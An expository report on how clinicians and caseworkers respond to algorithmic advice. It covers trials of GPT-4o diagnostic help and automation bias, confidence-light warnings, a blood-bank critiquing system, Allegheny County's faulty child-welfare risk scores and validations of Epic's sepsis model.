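GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ and GPT-4V are all old by the standards of 2026. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested three recent, fairly cheap models on photographs that patients had submitted. Depending on the measure, the models agreed with three dermatologists about as well as the dermatologists agreed with one another, or slightly less well. The best model cost less than half a cent per case. But the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, so a patient could not use it to decide which answers to doubt.

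These models worked without users, as the older ones did when they named the condition in 95% of cases in the Oxford study. A more knowledgeable model could improve little on that figure, though it could do much better at choosing the right service. To help people name the condition, it would have to ask about symptoms they leave out and make its best suggestion easier to recognise. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using those models will do any better.

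## Training, warnings and second checks as protection against wrong advice

Even a good model will sometimes be wrong, and its users need a way to notice. A hospital could teach its doctors what LLMs tend to get wrong, put a warning beside doubtful advice, or let the doctor decide first and have the computer check her work. A group at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan, led by the computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, has run three randomized trials on how doctors handle an LLM's advice. All the doctors had taken a course on LLMs beforehand, so the trials show how trained doctors behave, but not how much the training changed their behavior.

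### What trained doctors gained from GPT-4o

The first trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, ran from December 2024 to May 2025 with 60 licensed physicians. They had 20 hours of training, which according to LUMS covered how to spot the AI's mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned them to use conventional reference sources either alone or with GPT-4o. Each had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. Graders scored the list of possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, and the proposed next steps, so the score covers much more than the final diagnosis.

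The 58 doctors who finished scored 71.4% per case with GPT-4o and 42.6% without it. Both groups took about ten minutes per case. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors using it, so the doctors with its help closed about 70% of the gap between unaided doctors and the model.

LUMS adds that physicians outperformed the model in 31% of cases. Qazi says these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the model seems to have missed. A doctor who could recognise such cases in advance would do better than the model, but the researchers identified them afterwards by comparing scores. Some of these results may be due to chance, since the weaker of two candidates sometimes scores higher on a single question.

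American doctors gained far less in a very similar trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians scored 76% with an LLM and 74% without, while the LLM alone scored 16 points above the unaided group. The Lahore course might explain the difference between the trials, since the Americans had not taken a course first.

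The training may explain part of the result. But the unaided doctors in Lahore scored 42.6%, far below the Americans' 74%, and doctors who have no good idea of their own have more reason to accept the computer's. Because both Lahore groups had the training, the trial can't show whether it taught doctors to use an LLM well or simply led them to follow it more. Both kinds of doctor would score about the same as long as the model is usually right.

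### Three wrong recommendations in six

The group's second trial can partly separate them. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), set out to measure automation bias in doctors using GPT-4o, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through the same six cases. Half could read GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other half could read recommendations in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors for three of the six cases. Reading the recommendations was optional, and everyone could also use conventional sources.

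| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The raw difference is one group's score minus the other's. The adjusted difference comes from a statistical model that estimates what the gap would have been if the two groups had been alike in other respects. With only 22 doctors in each group, chance can easily put more of the able or experienced ones on one side. Suppose the doctors who got the flawed advice would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others had everyone seen the same advice. The raw difference would then understate the harm by 2.4 points, and the adjustment would raise it from 11.6 to 14.0. The abstract gives only the result of the adjustment, so the actual imbalance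 may have been different, such as some doctors not finishing every case.

The choice between the raw and adjusted figures matters little, because the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted loss runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points and includes the raw figure.

However, both figures are averages over six cases, and in three of those the advice was sound for everyone. If the errors did harm only in the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was twice as large, at 23 points raw or 28 adjusted. Doctors who saw a flawed recommendation would then have put the right diagnosis first about 62% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the other group. The assumption may be slightly off, because a doctor who catches one error may start to distrust the good advice too.

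Doctors' scores varied much more in the group given flawed recommendations (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, compared with 19.7). This difference is larger than a uniform drop on three cases would produce. Some doctors probably recognized a flawed recommendation and lost few points, while others largely followed it.

The trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without advice, so the 14 points include both the help that doctors missed and the harm from being misled. In the first trial, similarly trained doctors without an LLM scored 42.6%. Scores from the two trials are only roughly comparable, but the doctors in the second trial may well have done better with advice that was wrong half the time than with none. Still, the result shows that 20 hours of training, together with the freedom to ignore the advice, is not enough protection.

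### A traffic light beside the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the third trial, which recruited 72 trained physicians and used a later model, ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups saw deliberate errors in three of the six cases. One group also saw a warning, which the researchers call a nudge because doctors are free to ignore it. The warning gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets and showed a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light next to each recommendation.

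ClinicalTrials.Veeva's entry of the same title explains how the program chose the light's colour. Three LLMs each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the program averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%. If the three models give confidence ratings of 95, 90 and 40, the average is 75 and the light is red, even though two of the ratings are very high. Ratings of 90, 85 and 70 average nearly 82, so the light is orange. Green requires a rating of 100 from all three models. A red light means only that the average rating is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, so the recommendation may still be more likely right than wrong.

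In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the doctors with the warning scored 7.6 points higher than those without it. This suggests that a warning can recover a little over half of the 14 points lost in the second trial.

That estimate is weak. The confidence interval for the gain runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the gain could be anywhere from a tenth of the loss to nearly all of it. The two trials used different models and doctors. The third trial also had no group with unaltered advice, so its own loss is unknown. Some of the 7.6 points may come from the three cases with correct advice, if a reassuring colour made doctors readier to accept it. A trial with four groups, testing advice with and without errors, each with and without the light, would settle most of these questions.

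The trial tested the two parts of the warning together, but the light probably accounted for most of the effect. A doctor who knows that a model is right 80% of the time still cannot tell which of six recommendations to doubt, and similar information did not protect the students in Wuhan. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (2026) tested a general disclaimer on 186 fourth-year medical students and found that it failed.

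### When the light is wrong

The light can fail by showing orange or green when a recommendation is wrong, or red when it is right. Qazi and colleagues planned to compare the light's effect across colours, but their abstract reports only the overall difference.

The first failure is likely to be more common in a clinic than it was in the trial. One of the three rating models was GPT-5.1, which had also produced the advice being rated. This probably did no harm in the trial, because the researchers had inserted the errors and GPT-5.1 was not particularly likely to rate them highly. In a clinic, the errors would be the model's own, and whatever led it to a wrong diagnosis would probably also lead it to state high confidence in that diagnosis. The other two models may make the same error if they were trained on similar texts. Stated confidence was a poor guide in Dolphin and Knowles's test on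 skin photographs, and averaging it helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

Doctors would probably be less careful with a wrong recommendation if the light beside it was orange or green. Clinicians in the Michigan study of withheld estimates and the British screening readers seem to have taken even a lack of advice from the software as reassurance. The Lahore program displayed a standard safety warning even when the light was green, but if general disclaimers do not work on their own, this one is unlikely to undo the reassurance of a green light.

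The second failure, a red light beside good advice, depends on how often the advice is wrong. In the table, which uses invented rates, the light turns red for 70% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones.

| Wrong recommendations in 100 | Red lights beside wrong advice | Red lights beside right advice | Share of red lights that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (as in the trial) | 35 | 5 | 88% |
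| 20 | 14 | 8 | 64% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 27% |

When half the advice is wrong, as in Lahore, a doctor who distrusts every red light is nearly always right. If the model improves and errs in five cases out of 100, almost three-quarters of the red lights appear beside correct advice. The doctor then either rejects much of that correct advice or develops alert fatigue and ignores the red lights. A warning that works well in an experiment where the advice is often wrong may therefore need a much stricter threshold in daily use, which makes it miss more errors.

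### Whether doctors learn from their patients

Doctors might learn from experience when a system is unreliable, and so not need a warning. If the software predicts that a drug is unlikely to help certain patients, but they keep recovering on it, an attentive doctor should begin to doubt the software. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with 223 physicians recruited online, who had more than ten years' experience on average.

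Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug's effect was the same in both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, so 70% recovered whether or not they were treated. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

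| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Useful drug: rated effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, the physicians treated patients largely as the labels suggested and still believed the labels after 60 patients. Where the drug worked, a physician left on average about 13 of the 30 low-sensitivity patients untreated, and six or seven of those would have recovered with the drug but not without it.

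The physicians' treatment choices made the false labels look true. In the first experiment, they treated more of the patients labelled high-sensitivity, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the others. A rough count of recoveries would have seemed to confirm the AI's prediction. To find the error, a physician had to compare only treated patients, 70% of whom recovered under both labels.

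In the second experiment, overall recovery was the same under both labels, so the false pattern did not arise in this way. But physicians still rated a useless drug at 67.6 for the high-sensitivity group. Both this rating and the one for the same group in the first experiment were close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered. Physicians seem to have judged the drug by how many patients got better on it and paid little attention to those who got better without it. On average, each physician had left about 25 patients untreated and seen about 18 of them recover, so they had evidence that the drug did not help.

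The physicians' judgments are partly defensible. With about 27 treated patients under one label and 17 under the other, the two groups' recovery rates would differ by 14 points or more about a third of the time by chance alone. A physician who assumed the classification had been validated could reasonably give it more weight than her own small sample. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to an official system may be sensible when the disease is unfamiliar, and that they gave no information about whether the AI had been tested, but they argue that the recovery rates should at least have influenced the effectiveness ratings. This objection is strongest for the second experiment, because trust in the labels doesn't explain why physicians thought the drug helped patients the AI had marked as unlikely to respond.

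The study also does not show that doctors trust an AI more than other sources. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, ordinary internet users made the same mistakes with labels that were not attributed to an AI. In the first of the new experiments, physicians who viewed AI more favourably were no more influenced by the labels than the others, nor were those who thought this AI reliable. A label from a committee of specialists might have had the same effect.

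The task was artificial, with no patient histories and only one decision to make, but it was much easier than practice in one respect, because the outcome appeared at once. A real doctor may not learn how a patient fared until weeks later, after seeing dozens of others, if at all. If people can miss a wrong classification over 60 patients with instant feedback, a hospital can't count on its staff to discover one from experience. Whoever keeps the records has to compare the outcomes of treated and untreated patients under each label.

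### Letting the user decide first

In all these studies, the advice was available before the doctor had committed to an answer. A critiquing system gives its advice afterwards. It monitors the user's work and displays a warning only if it detects a problem. In the 1990s, researchers at Ohio State University built one for blood banks, called the Antibody Identification Assistant (AIDA).

Before a transfusion, a laboratory must check whether the patient's blood contains antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. A technologist mixes the patient's serum with test cells whose surface markers are known, and records which cells react. Suppose a cell with the markers K and E reacts, a cell with only K does not, and a cell with only E does. The second cell suggests that the patient has no antibody against K, so the technologist crosses K off, and an antibody against E explains the other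 two reactions. A real panel of test cells has far more markers, and a patient may have several antibodies at once. The rule for crossing off markers also has exceptions, because a weak antibody sometimes fails to react with a cell that carries its marker.

The technologist records each of these steps on the screen, so the computer can check them. If she crosses off an antibody that the reactions do not exclude, for instance, the computer can warn her before the mistake affects the rest of the analysis.

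In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) gave four cases to two groups of medical technologists, one using the AIDA critiquing system and one without any computer support. The group with AIDA misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases (p < 0.000005). Its members also tended to do better on the one case for which the system's knowledge was not fully adequate, though Guerlain and colleagues describe this only as a trend.

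The fourth case is interesting because a computer working outside its competence usually makes its users' decisions worse, as the flight planner did when it proposed a complete route between two storms. One case and a trend do not prove that critiquing avoids this, but they suggest that a critiquing system can be useful despite gaps in its knowledge. If it doesn't detect that a case is unusual, it may give no useful advice, but the technologist still has her own analysis. When a system proposes the answer instead, she starts her reasoning from advice affected by the same gap.

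The experiment can't show that criticism is better than advice, because the comparison group had no computer. A pilot study by the same researchers comes closer to testing this. In *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (online since 2020), Guerlain, Smith and colleagues compared two versions of the software with 32 certified technologists. One version carried out parts of the analysis when asked, and the other criticised the technologists' work as they did those parts themselves. The first version led to 29% more errors, or about 13 for every 10 with the second. The study was small, but its result agrees with the flight-planning experiments.

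Guerlain and colleagues attribute the benefit to each side being able to check the other. The computer can check the technologist's reasoning for errors, and she can judge its warnings because she has just worked through the same data. A doctor who reads a finished recommendation from an LLM still has to work through the data to judge it, and the Lahore doctors who followed the planted errors presumably did not.

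Deciding before seeing the advice is not enough to make people use it well. The dermatologists in Küper's study also answered first, and they ignored most of the software's correct advice. The difference may lie in what the software shows the user. The dermatologists saw only a rating, which gave them nothing to check. When the software flags a particular step, with a message such as "cell 2 does not exclude this antibody", the technologist can recheck that one result and see within seconds whether the objection is correct.

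A program that criticises a user's work also needs a record of the steps in that work. Antibody identification suits such a program because it consists of visible steps with fairly strict rules. Doctors don't enter much of their reasoning into a computer, and a program given only the final diagnosis can disagree with it but cannot find the faulty step. AI Consult, a program in Kenyan clinics, uses the entries that clinicians already make in the patient's record.

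The absence of an objection causes the same difficulty as the orange light. If the technologist and the computer make the same mistake, the computer raises no objection, and she may take this as confirmation. She is still no worse off than if the computer had proposed the wrong answer, unless she has come to rely on the computer and checks her own work less. The AIDA experiment covered four cases, too few for such a habit to develop.

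The method probably helps beginners least. A doctor who would get most of a case wrong on her own, as many did in the first Lahore trial, would receive many objections and have little knowledge to judge them with. She might learn a lot from them, but a direct recommendation may help her current patient more, even if the model is sometimes wrong.

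## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County: staff facing faulty risk scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a software fault showed wrong risk scores to child-welfare staff who were making decisions about real families. The county disclosed the fault and let outsiders study it, so there is some evidence of how people treat faulty advice in real work, as well as from the Lahore study, where researchers had to plant the errors.

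The county's hotline records about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). A call screener talks to a teacher, neighbour or relative who suspects neglect or abuse, looks up the family in the county's records, and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. The rules require an investigation when a call concerns bodily injury or sexual abuse, but staff can decide whether to investigate most other reports. If they decide wrongly, they may send a social worker into the home of a family that has done nothing wrong, or miss a danger that can lead to a child's death.

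### A score from 1 to 20

In August 2016, the county gave its screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, built by a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. The first version, described in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), combined two statistical models trained on reports from 2010 to 2014. One estimated how likely the county was to place a child outside the home, and the other how likely someone was to report the child again. Both used records on everyone named in the report, covering age and other personal details, earlier child-welfare cases, public benefits, criminal justice and mental-health or addiction treatment.

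The program converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and displayed only the highest one. If a report concerned two children with placement scores of 9 and 14 and re-report scores of 12 and 19, the screener would see 19. If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the program also displayed a "mandatory" flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. The family in this example would get no flag, because its highest placement score is 14.

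The score comes without reasons, and even a correctly calculated one is a rough guide. *Better Together?* (2025), a study of a similar tool in another county, cites an accuracy figure (AUC) of 0.72 for Allegheny. If we pick at random one child whom the county later removed from home and one whom it did not, the model gives the first child the higher score about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

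### When the score was wrong

The scores were faulty because the database queries that supplied the models sometimes returned zero where the records contained something else. A parent with several earlier reports could therefore be scored as having none. To find out what staff should have seen, De-Arteaga and colleagues used scores from a later run of the same models on corrected inputs. These scores are an imperfect standard because the records could have changed since the call, for example if staff had learned that a different adult was responsible.

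Two years later, the same researchers returned to the fault in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). They give counts for 10,946 reports between August 2016 and December 2017 in which staff had a choice. Only 22% of the displayed scores exactly matched the recalculated ones. Most errors were small, but even a small one could remove a flag.

| | Flag displayed | No flag displayed |
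|---|---|---|
| Recalculated score called for a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Recalculated score did not call for one | 41 | 8,056 |

More than two-thirds of the cases that should have had a flag did not get one, while only 41 cases were flagged by mistake. We can therefore learn a good deal from the fault about what staff do when a warning is missing, but very little about how they treat a false alarm.

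Staff investigated cases that wrongly lacked a flag about as often as cases that were correctly flagged. In the 2020 paper, this was true even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. Unlike the British mammogram readers, who seem to have been reassured when software marked nothing, the screeners apparently were not reassured by a missing flag.

Staff investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake. In their 2020 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude from this that staff were more likely to override a wrong flag than a right one. If the number of mistaken flags was close to the 41 in the later paper, the difference is about four cases and could easily be chance.

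Fogliato and colleagues also compared wrongly flagged cases with similar cases that had no flag. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with the mistaken flag (p = 0.02, above their threshold of 0.01). When staff did investigate wrongly flagged cases, they seem to have less often found a reason to offer services or reopen an old case. So the flag may have led to investigations that some families did not need. The 2022 paper therefore reports a slight tendency towards automation bias with the flag, which the 2020 abstract does not mention.

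### What the comparison can establish

The investigation rates are good evidence that screeners did not blindly follow the score. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose displayed score was too low and around 30% of the others. If they had followed the score alone, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score equally often.

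It is weaker evidence that they noticed the errors, because a screener who never looked at the score and decided from the call and the family's file would produce the same pattern. Some did look, or at least their decisions changed after the tool arrived. In cases that deserved a flag, the investigation rate rose from 58% before deployment to 71% afterwards, while the overall rate stayed near 45%. (The later paper selects cases differently and reports a rise from 65% to 77%.) Oddly, most of these cases had no flag on the screen. Fogliato and colleagues note that many still had fairly high scores, and suggest that the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general.

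In a more recent study, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they gave such scores little weight. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores. They paid attention to extreme ones but were unlikely to change a decision to match. They said the algorithm relied too much on the past and lacked context.

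The errors were also not random. Replacing a count with zero changes nothing for a family with no history, so the families with scores that were too low would mostly have had long records. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from other data about the case. Staff may have investigated the families with low scores more often because they were at higher risk in ways that even the recalculated score did not capture.

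Later outcomes suggest that the investigations were justified. Among investigated families in the same band of displayed scores, more than half of those whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. But this outcome is known only for families that staff chose to investigate, so it is no guide to whether they closed dangerous cases. Uptake and resistance are also unknown, because nobody recorded the screeners' first opinions. A randomized trial could separate the effect of a wrong score from the family's risk, but it would require deliberately giving staff wrong scores about real children.

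### What the screeners knew

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors after the tool had been in use for about five years. Staff often had facts that were not available to the model. In one case, the score appeared to be high because of the father's record, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting, and the model had no data about the visit.

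Screeners also asked why a family's record looked as it did. Earlier reports raise the score, but they sometimes concluded from the phone calls that two parents in a custody fight were reporting each other. Since 2018, the model has used the type of allegation, in broad categories such as neglect or substance abuse, but these don't show whether the caller has a grudge.

This kind of knowledge is valuable because its errors are largely independent of the software's. As an invented example, suppose the software misses 10 of 100 dangerous cases and a screener relying on the call would miss 20. If they miss cases for unrelated reasons, both will miss only two. If the screener checks the score against the same faulty inputs, she is likely to miss most of the 10 that the software missed. The Allegheny screeners had both the call and the county's records, which were still correct because the fault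 affected only the queries.

If the program had explained its score by displaying "earlier reports: 0" beside it, a screener with the family's file open could have seen the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise this possibility, but also the possibility that staff would have trusted the summary and stopped reading the file. They also ask whether newer staff would do as well as the screeners they studied, who had learned to read the raw records before the tool existed. By the time Kawakami and colleagues visited, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool.

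Staff knew very little about the model. The county publishes its methods, but it deliberately told screeners little so that they would not manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Staff tried to work out how the model behaved by betting on what a score would be, or by calculating a score with and without a particular relative. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Some of their conclusions were right, such as that younger children raise the score. But they also believed that more people in a report always meant a higher score, when a larger number of children lowers it. A screener with that belief might wrongly discount a high score for a large family.

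Staff who disagreed with the score also faced extra work and scrutiny. To close a flagged case, they had to write out their reasons, and an analytics team discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings. Some staff said they sometimes went along with the score against their own judgement. Several had stopped reporting possible errors because the replies mostly explained why the score was right. A low override rate in this office would therefore be weak evidence of how often staff thought the tool was correct. The interviews cannot show how common any of this was, and they describe a later version of the tool than the faulty one.

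### Race, disability and the choice of outcome

About half of the children in these reports were Black, and critics feared that the tool would perpetuate past discrimination. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared staff decisions with those that would have resulted from using the score alone.

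| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The racial disparity in staff's decisions was almost the same after the tool was introduced as before. It was smaller only in comparison with a policy of following the score alone, which the county never adopted. That policy would also have investigated more children of both races, which can widen the gap by itself. But when Fogliato and colleagues held the overall rate constant, the score alone still gave a gap of 15 points, compared with 9 for staff (they compared reports involving at least one Black child with all others). Automating the decisions would therefore probably have made them more unequal.

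The county had questioned the data behind the original analysis and supplied a corrected set. The findings on race did not change, but the comparison of accuracy reversed. On the original data, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. On the corrected data, the score was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate, and they doubt that the measure is fair to staff, who were not trying to predict what the score predicts.

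Screeners mostly ask whether a child is safe now, while the model predicts whether the child will be placed outside the home or reported again within two years. Those events are also weak proxies for harm, because a placement is an official decision and a new report only means that someone called. If teachers report poor families more readily, or officials are quicker to remove Black children, a model trained on those events will give the affected families higher risk scores. The methodology report for the second version, Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), has an appendix classifying hospital injuries. Injuries are a better outcome for checking the scores because they don't depend on a caseworker's decision, though they leave out most neglect.

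The objection about disability concerns the tool's inputs. Kawakami and colleagues report that the second version gives a small positive weight to records of substance abuse and a small negative weight to records of neurotic disorders. Parents who pay for private treatment may not appear in these records. PMC Intelligence Desk (2026), in *The Number That Knocks*, claims that a federal inquiry into disability discrimination has been open since 2022 without public findings. The article is unsigned and comes from an advocacy group, so its account needs confirmation from a better source.

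The county's main reply is that people still make the decisions. Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes the score as one part of a wider judgement and lists fewer needless investigations among the tool's aims. In 2018, a deputy director argued that screeners concentrated on the immediate allegation and did not yet trust the score as a guide to later risk. That year the county also stopped using public-benefit records in the model, which removed one of the most direct ways poverty could raise a score.

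Allegheny County DHS's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as still in use. It cites an independent ethical review that found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. The page also says that the score estimates the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". This overstates what the score can estimate, because the model was trained on placements and repeat calls.

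## Sepsis alerts: developers' figures and hospital results

In Allegheny County, screeners saw a score only when someone had called about a family. Sepsis software scores every patient in a hospital several times an hour and alerts staff whenever a score passes a set limit. Most of the patients it scores do not have sepsis and will not develop it during their stay, so false alarms are a constant problem.

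Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids, and delay is dangerous. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports 1.7 million adult hospital stays for sepsis a year in the United States, and cites research in which each hour of delay was associated with a 4% rise in mortality. The early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, are also common in other illnesses, so doctors can fail to recognize sepsis. A program can check every patient's pulse, temperature and blood results, which are already in the hospital's electronic records, even when the doctor is busy with someone else.

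### What a threshold does

A sepsis model gives each patient a risk score, and the hospital chooses the threshold score at which staff get an alert. The table shows a hypothetical model used on two wards with 2,000 patients each. At the low threshold, the model flags 80% of the patients with sepsis and 20% of the others. At the high threshold, it flags 50% and 5%.

| | 80 patients have sepsis, low threshold | 80 patients, high threshold | 20 patients have sepsis, low threshold | 20 patients, high threshold |
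|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 64 | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| Cases missed | 16 | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| False alarms | 384 | 96 | 396 | 99 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 14% | 29% | 4% | 9% |

On the first ward, the high threshold gives 288 fewer false alarms than the low one but misses 24 more patients with sepsis. A better model would reduce this trade-off, but no choice of threshold can avoid it. On the second ward, sepsis is a quarter as common, so at the low threshold the share of alerts that are correct falls from 14% to 4%, although the model works as before. A developer who tests a model on very sick patients can therefore truthfully report a higher share of correct alerts than any ordinary ward will get.

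### The Michigan test

More than half of American hospitals use electronic records from Epic Systems, which released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

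According to Fierce Healthcare, Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In Michigan the AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When set to alert at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

Whether the alerts could have helped depends on what the doctors were already doing. The published figures can be used to divide the sepsis cases roughly. In this division, "in time" means no later than three hours after sepsis began.

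| | Antibiotics in time | No antibiotics in time |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the patient | 660 | 183 |
| Model missed the patient | about 1,025 | about 684 |

The model could have sped up treatment for at most 183 patients, and staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient. Doctors treated about 1,025 patients in time whom the model had missed. If the doctors had come to be reassured by the absence of an alert, as the British mammogram readers seem to have been, the model could have done more harm than good.

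Healthcare Innovation reports that staff would have to evaluate 15 patients to find one with sepsis if each patient could set off only one alert. The counts above imply about eight, so the figure of 15 presumably uses a narrower time limit. If staff responded to every high score and looked for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one with sepsis.

Epic disputed the study. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and that ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one. Epic also said the model would probably have identified the 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

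The second point is fair, though it leaves out the 38 checks per patient. The first is weak because a score of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended, and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds missed at 6. The threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account.

Epic also cited Prisma Health, a hospital group in South Carolina, where mortality among sepsis patients had fallen by 4% with the model in a before-and-after comparison. The model looked far more accurate there: it caught 86% of cases, and 34% of its alerts were correct. But the South Carolina researchers identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and set the threshold at 5.

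### Predicting what the doctor already suspects

The definition of sepsis probably accounts for much of the disagreement. One of the Michigan researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on such data learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis. The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input, so the score meant to alert a doctor could rise because she had already begun treatment.

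In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 Michigan hospital stays. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians might suspect sepsis.

| Scores included | AUC | Cases flagged | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
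| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The high AUC of 0.87 includes scores calculated after the patient already had sepsis. When the researchers excluded scores calculated after doctors might have suspected sepsis, the model did slightly worse than guessing. Part of the drop may instead be due to the record containing fewer measurements early in a stay. Ordering a lactate test also doesn't prove that the doctor had recognised sepsis. But in 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of the orders treated as a sign of suspicion came before the patient met the sepsis criteria, so an alert could often have told the doctor little new.

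Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in two Texas emergency departments. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits and counts an alert as correct if sepsis occurred within six hours. The model caught 14.7% of cases, 7.6% of its alerts were correct, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, instead of billing codes, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026).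 For each health system, they set the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms among visits without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

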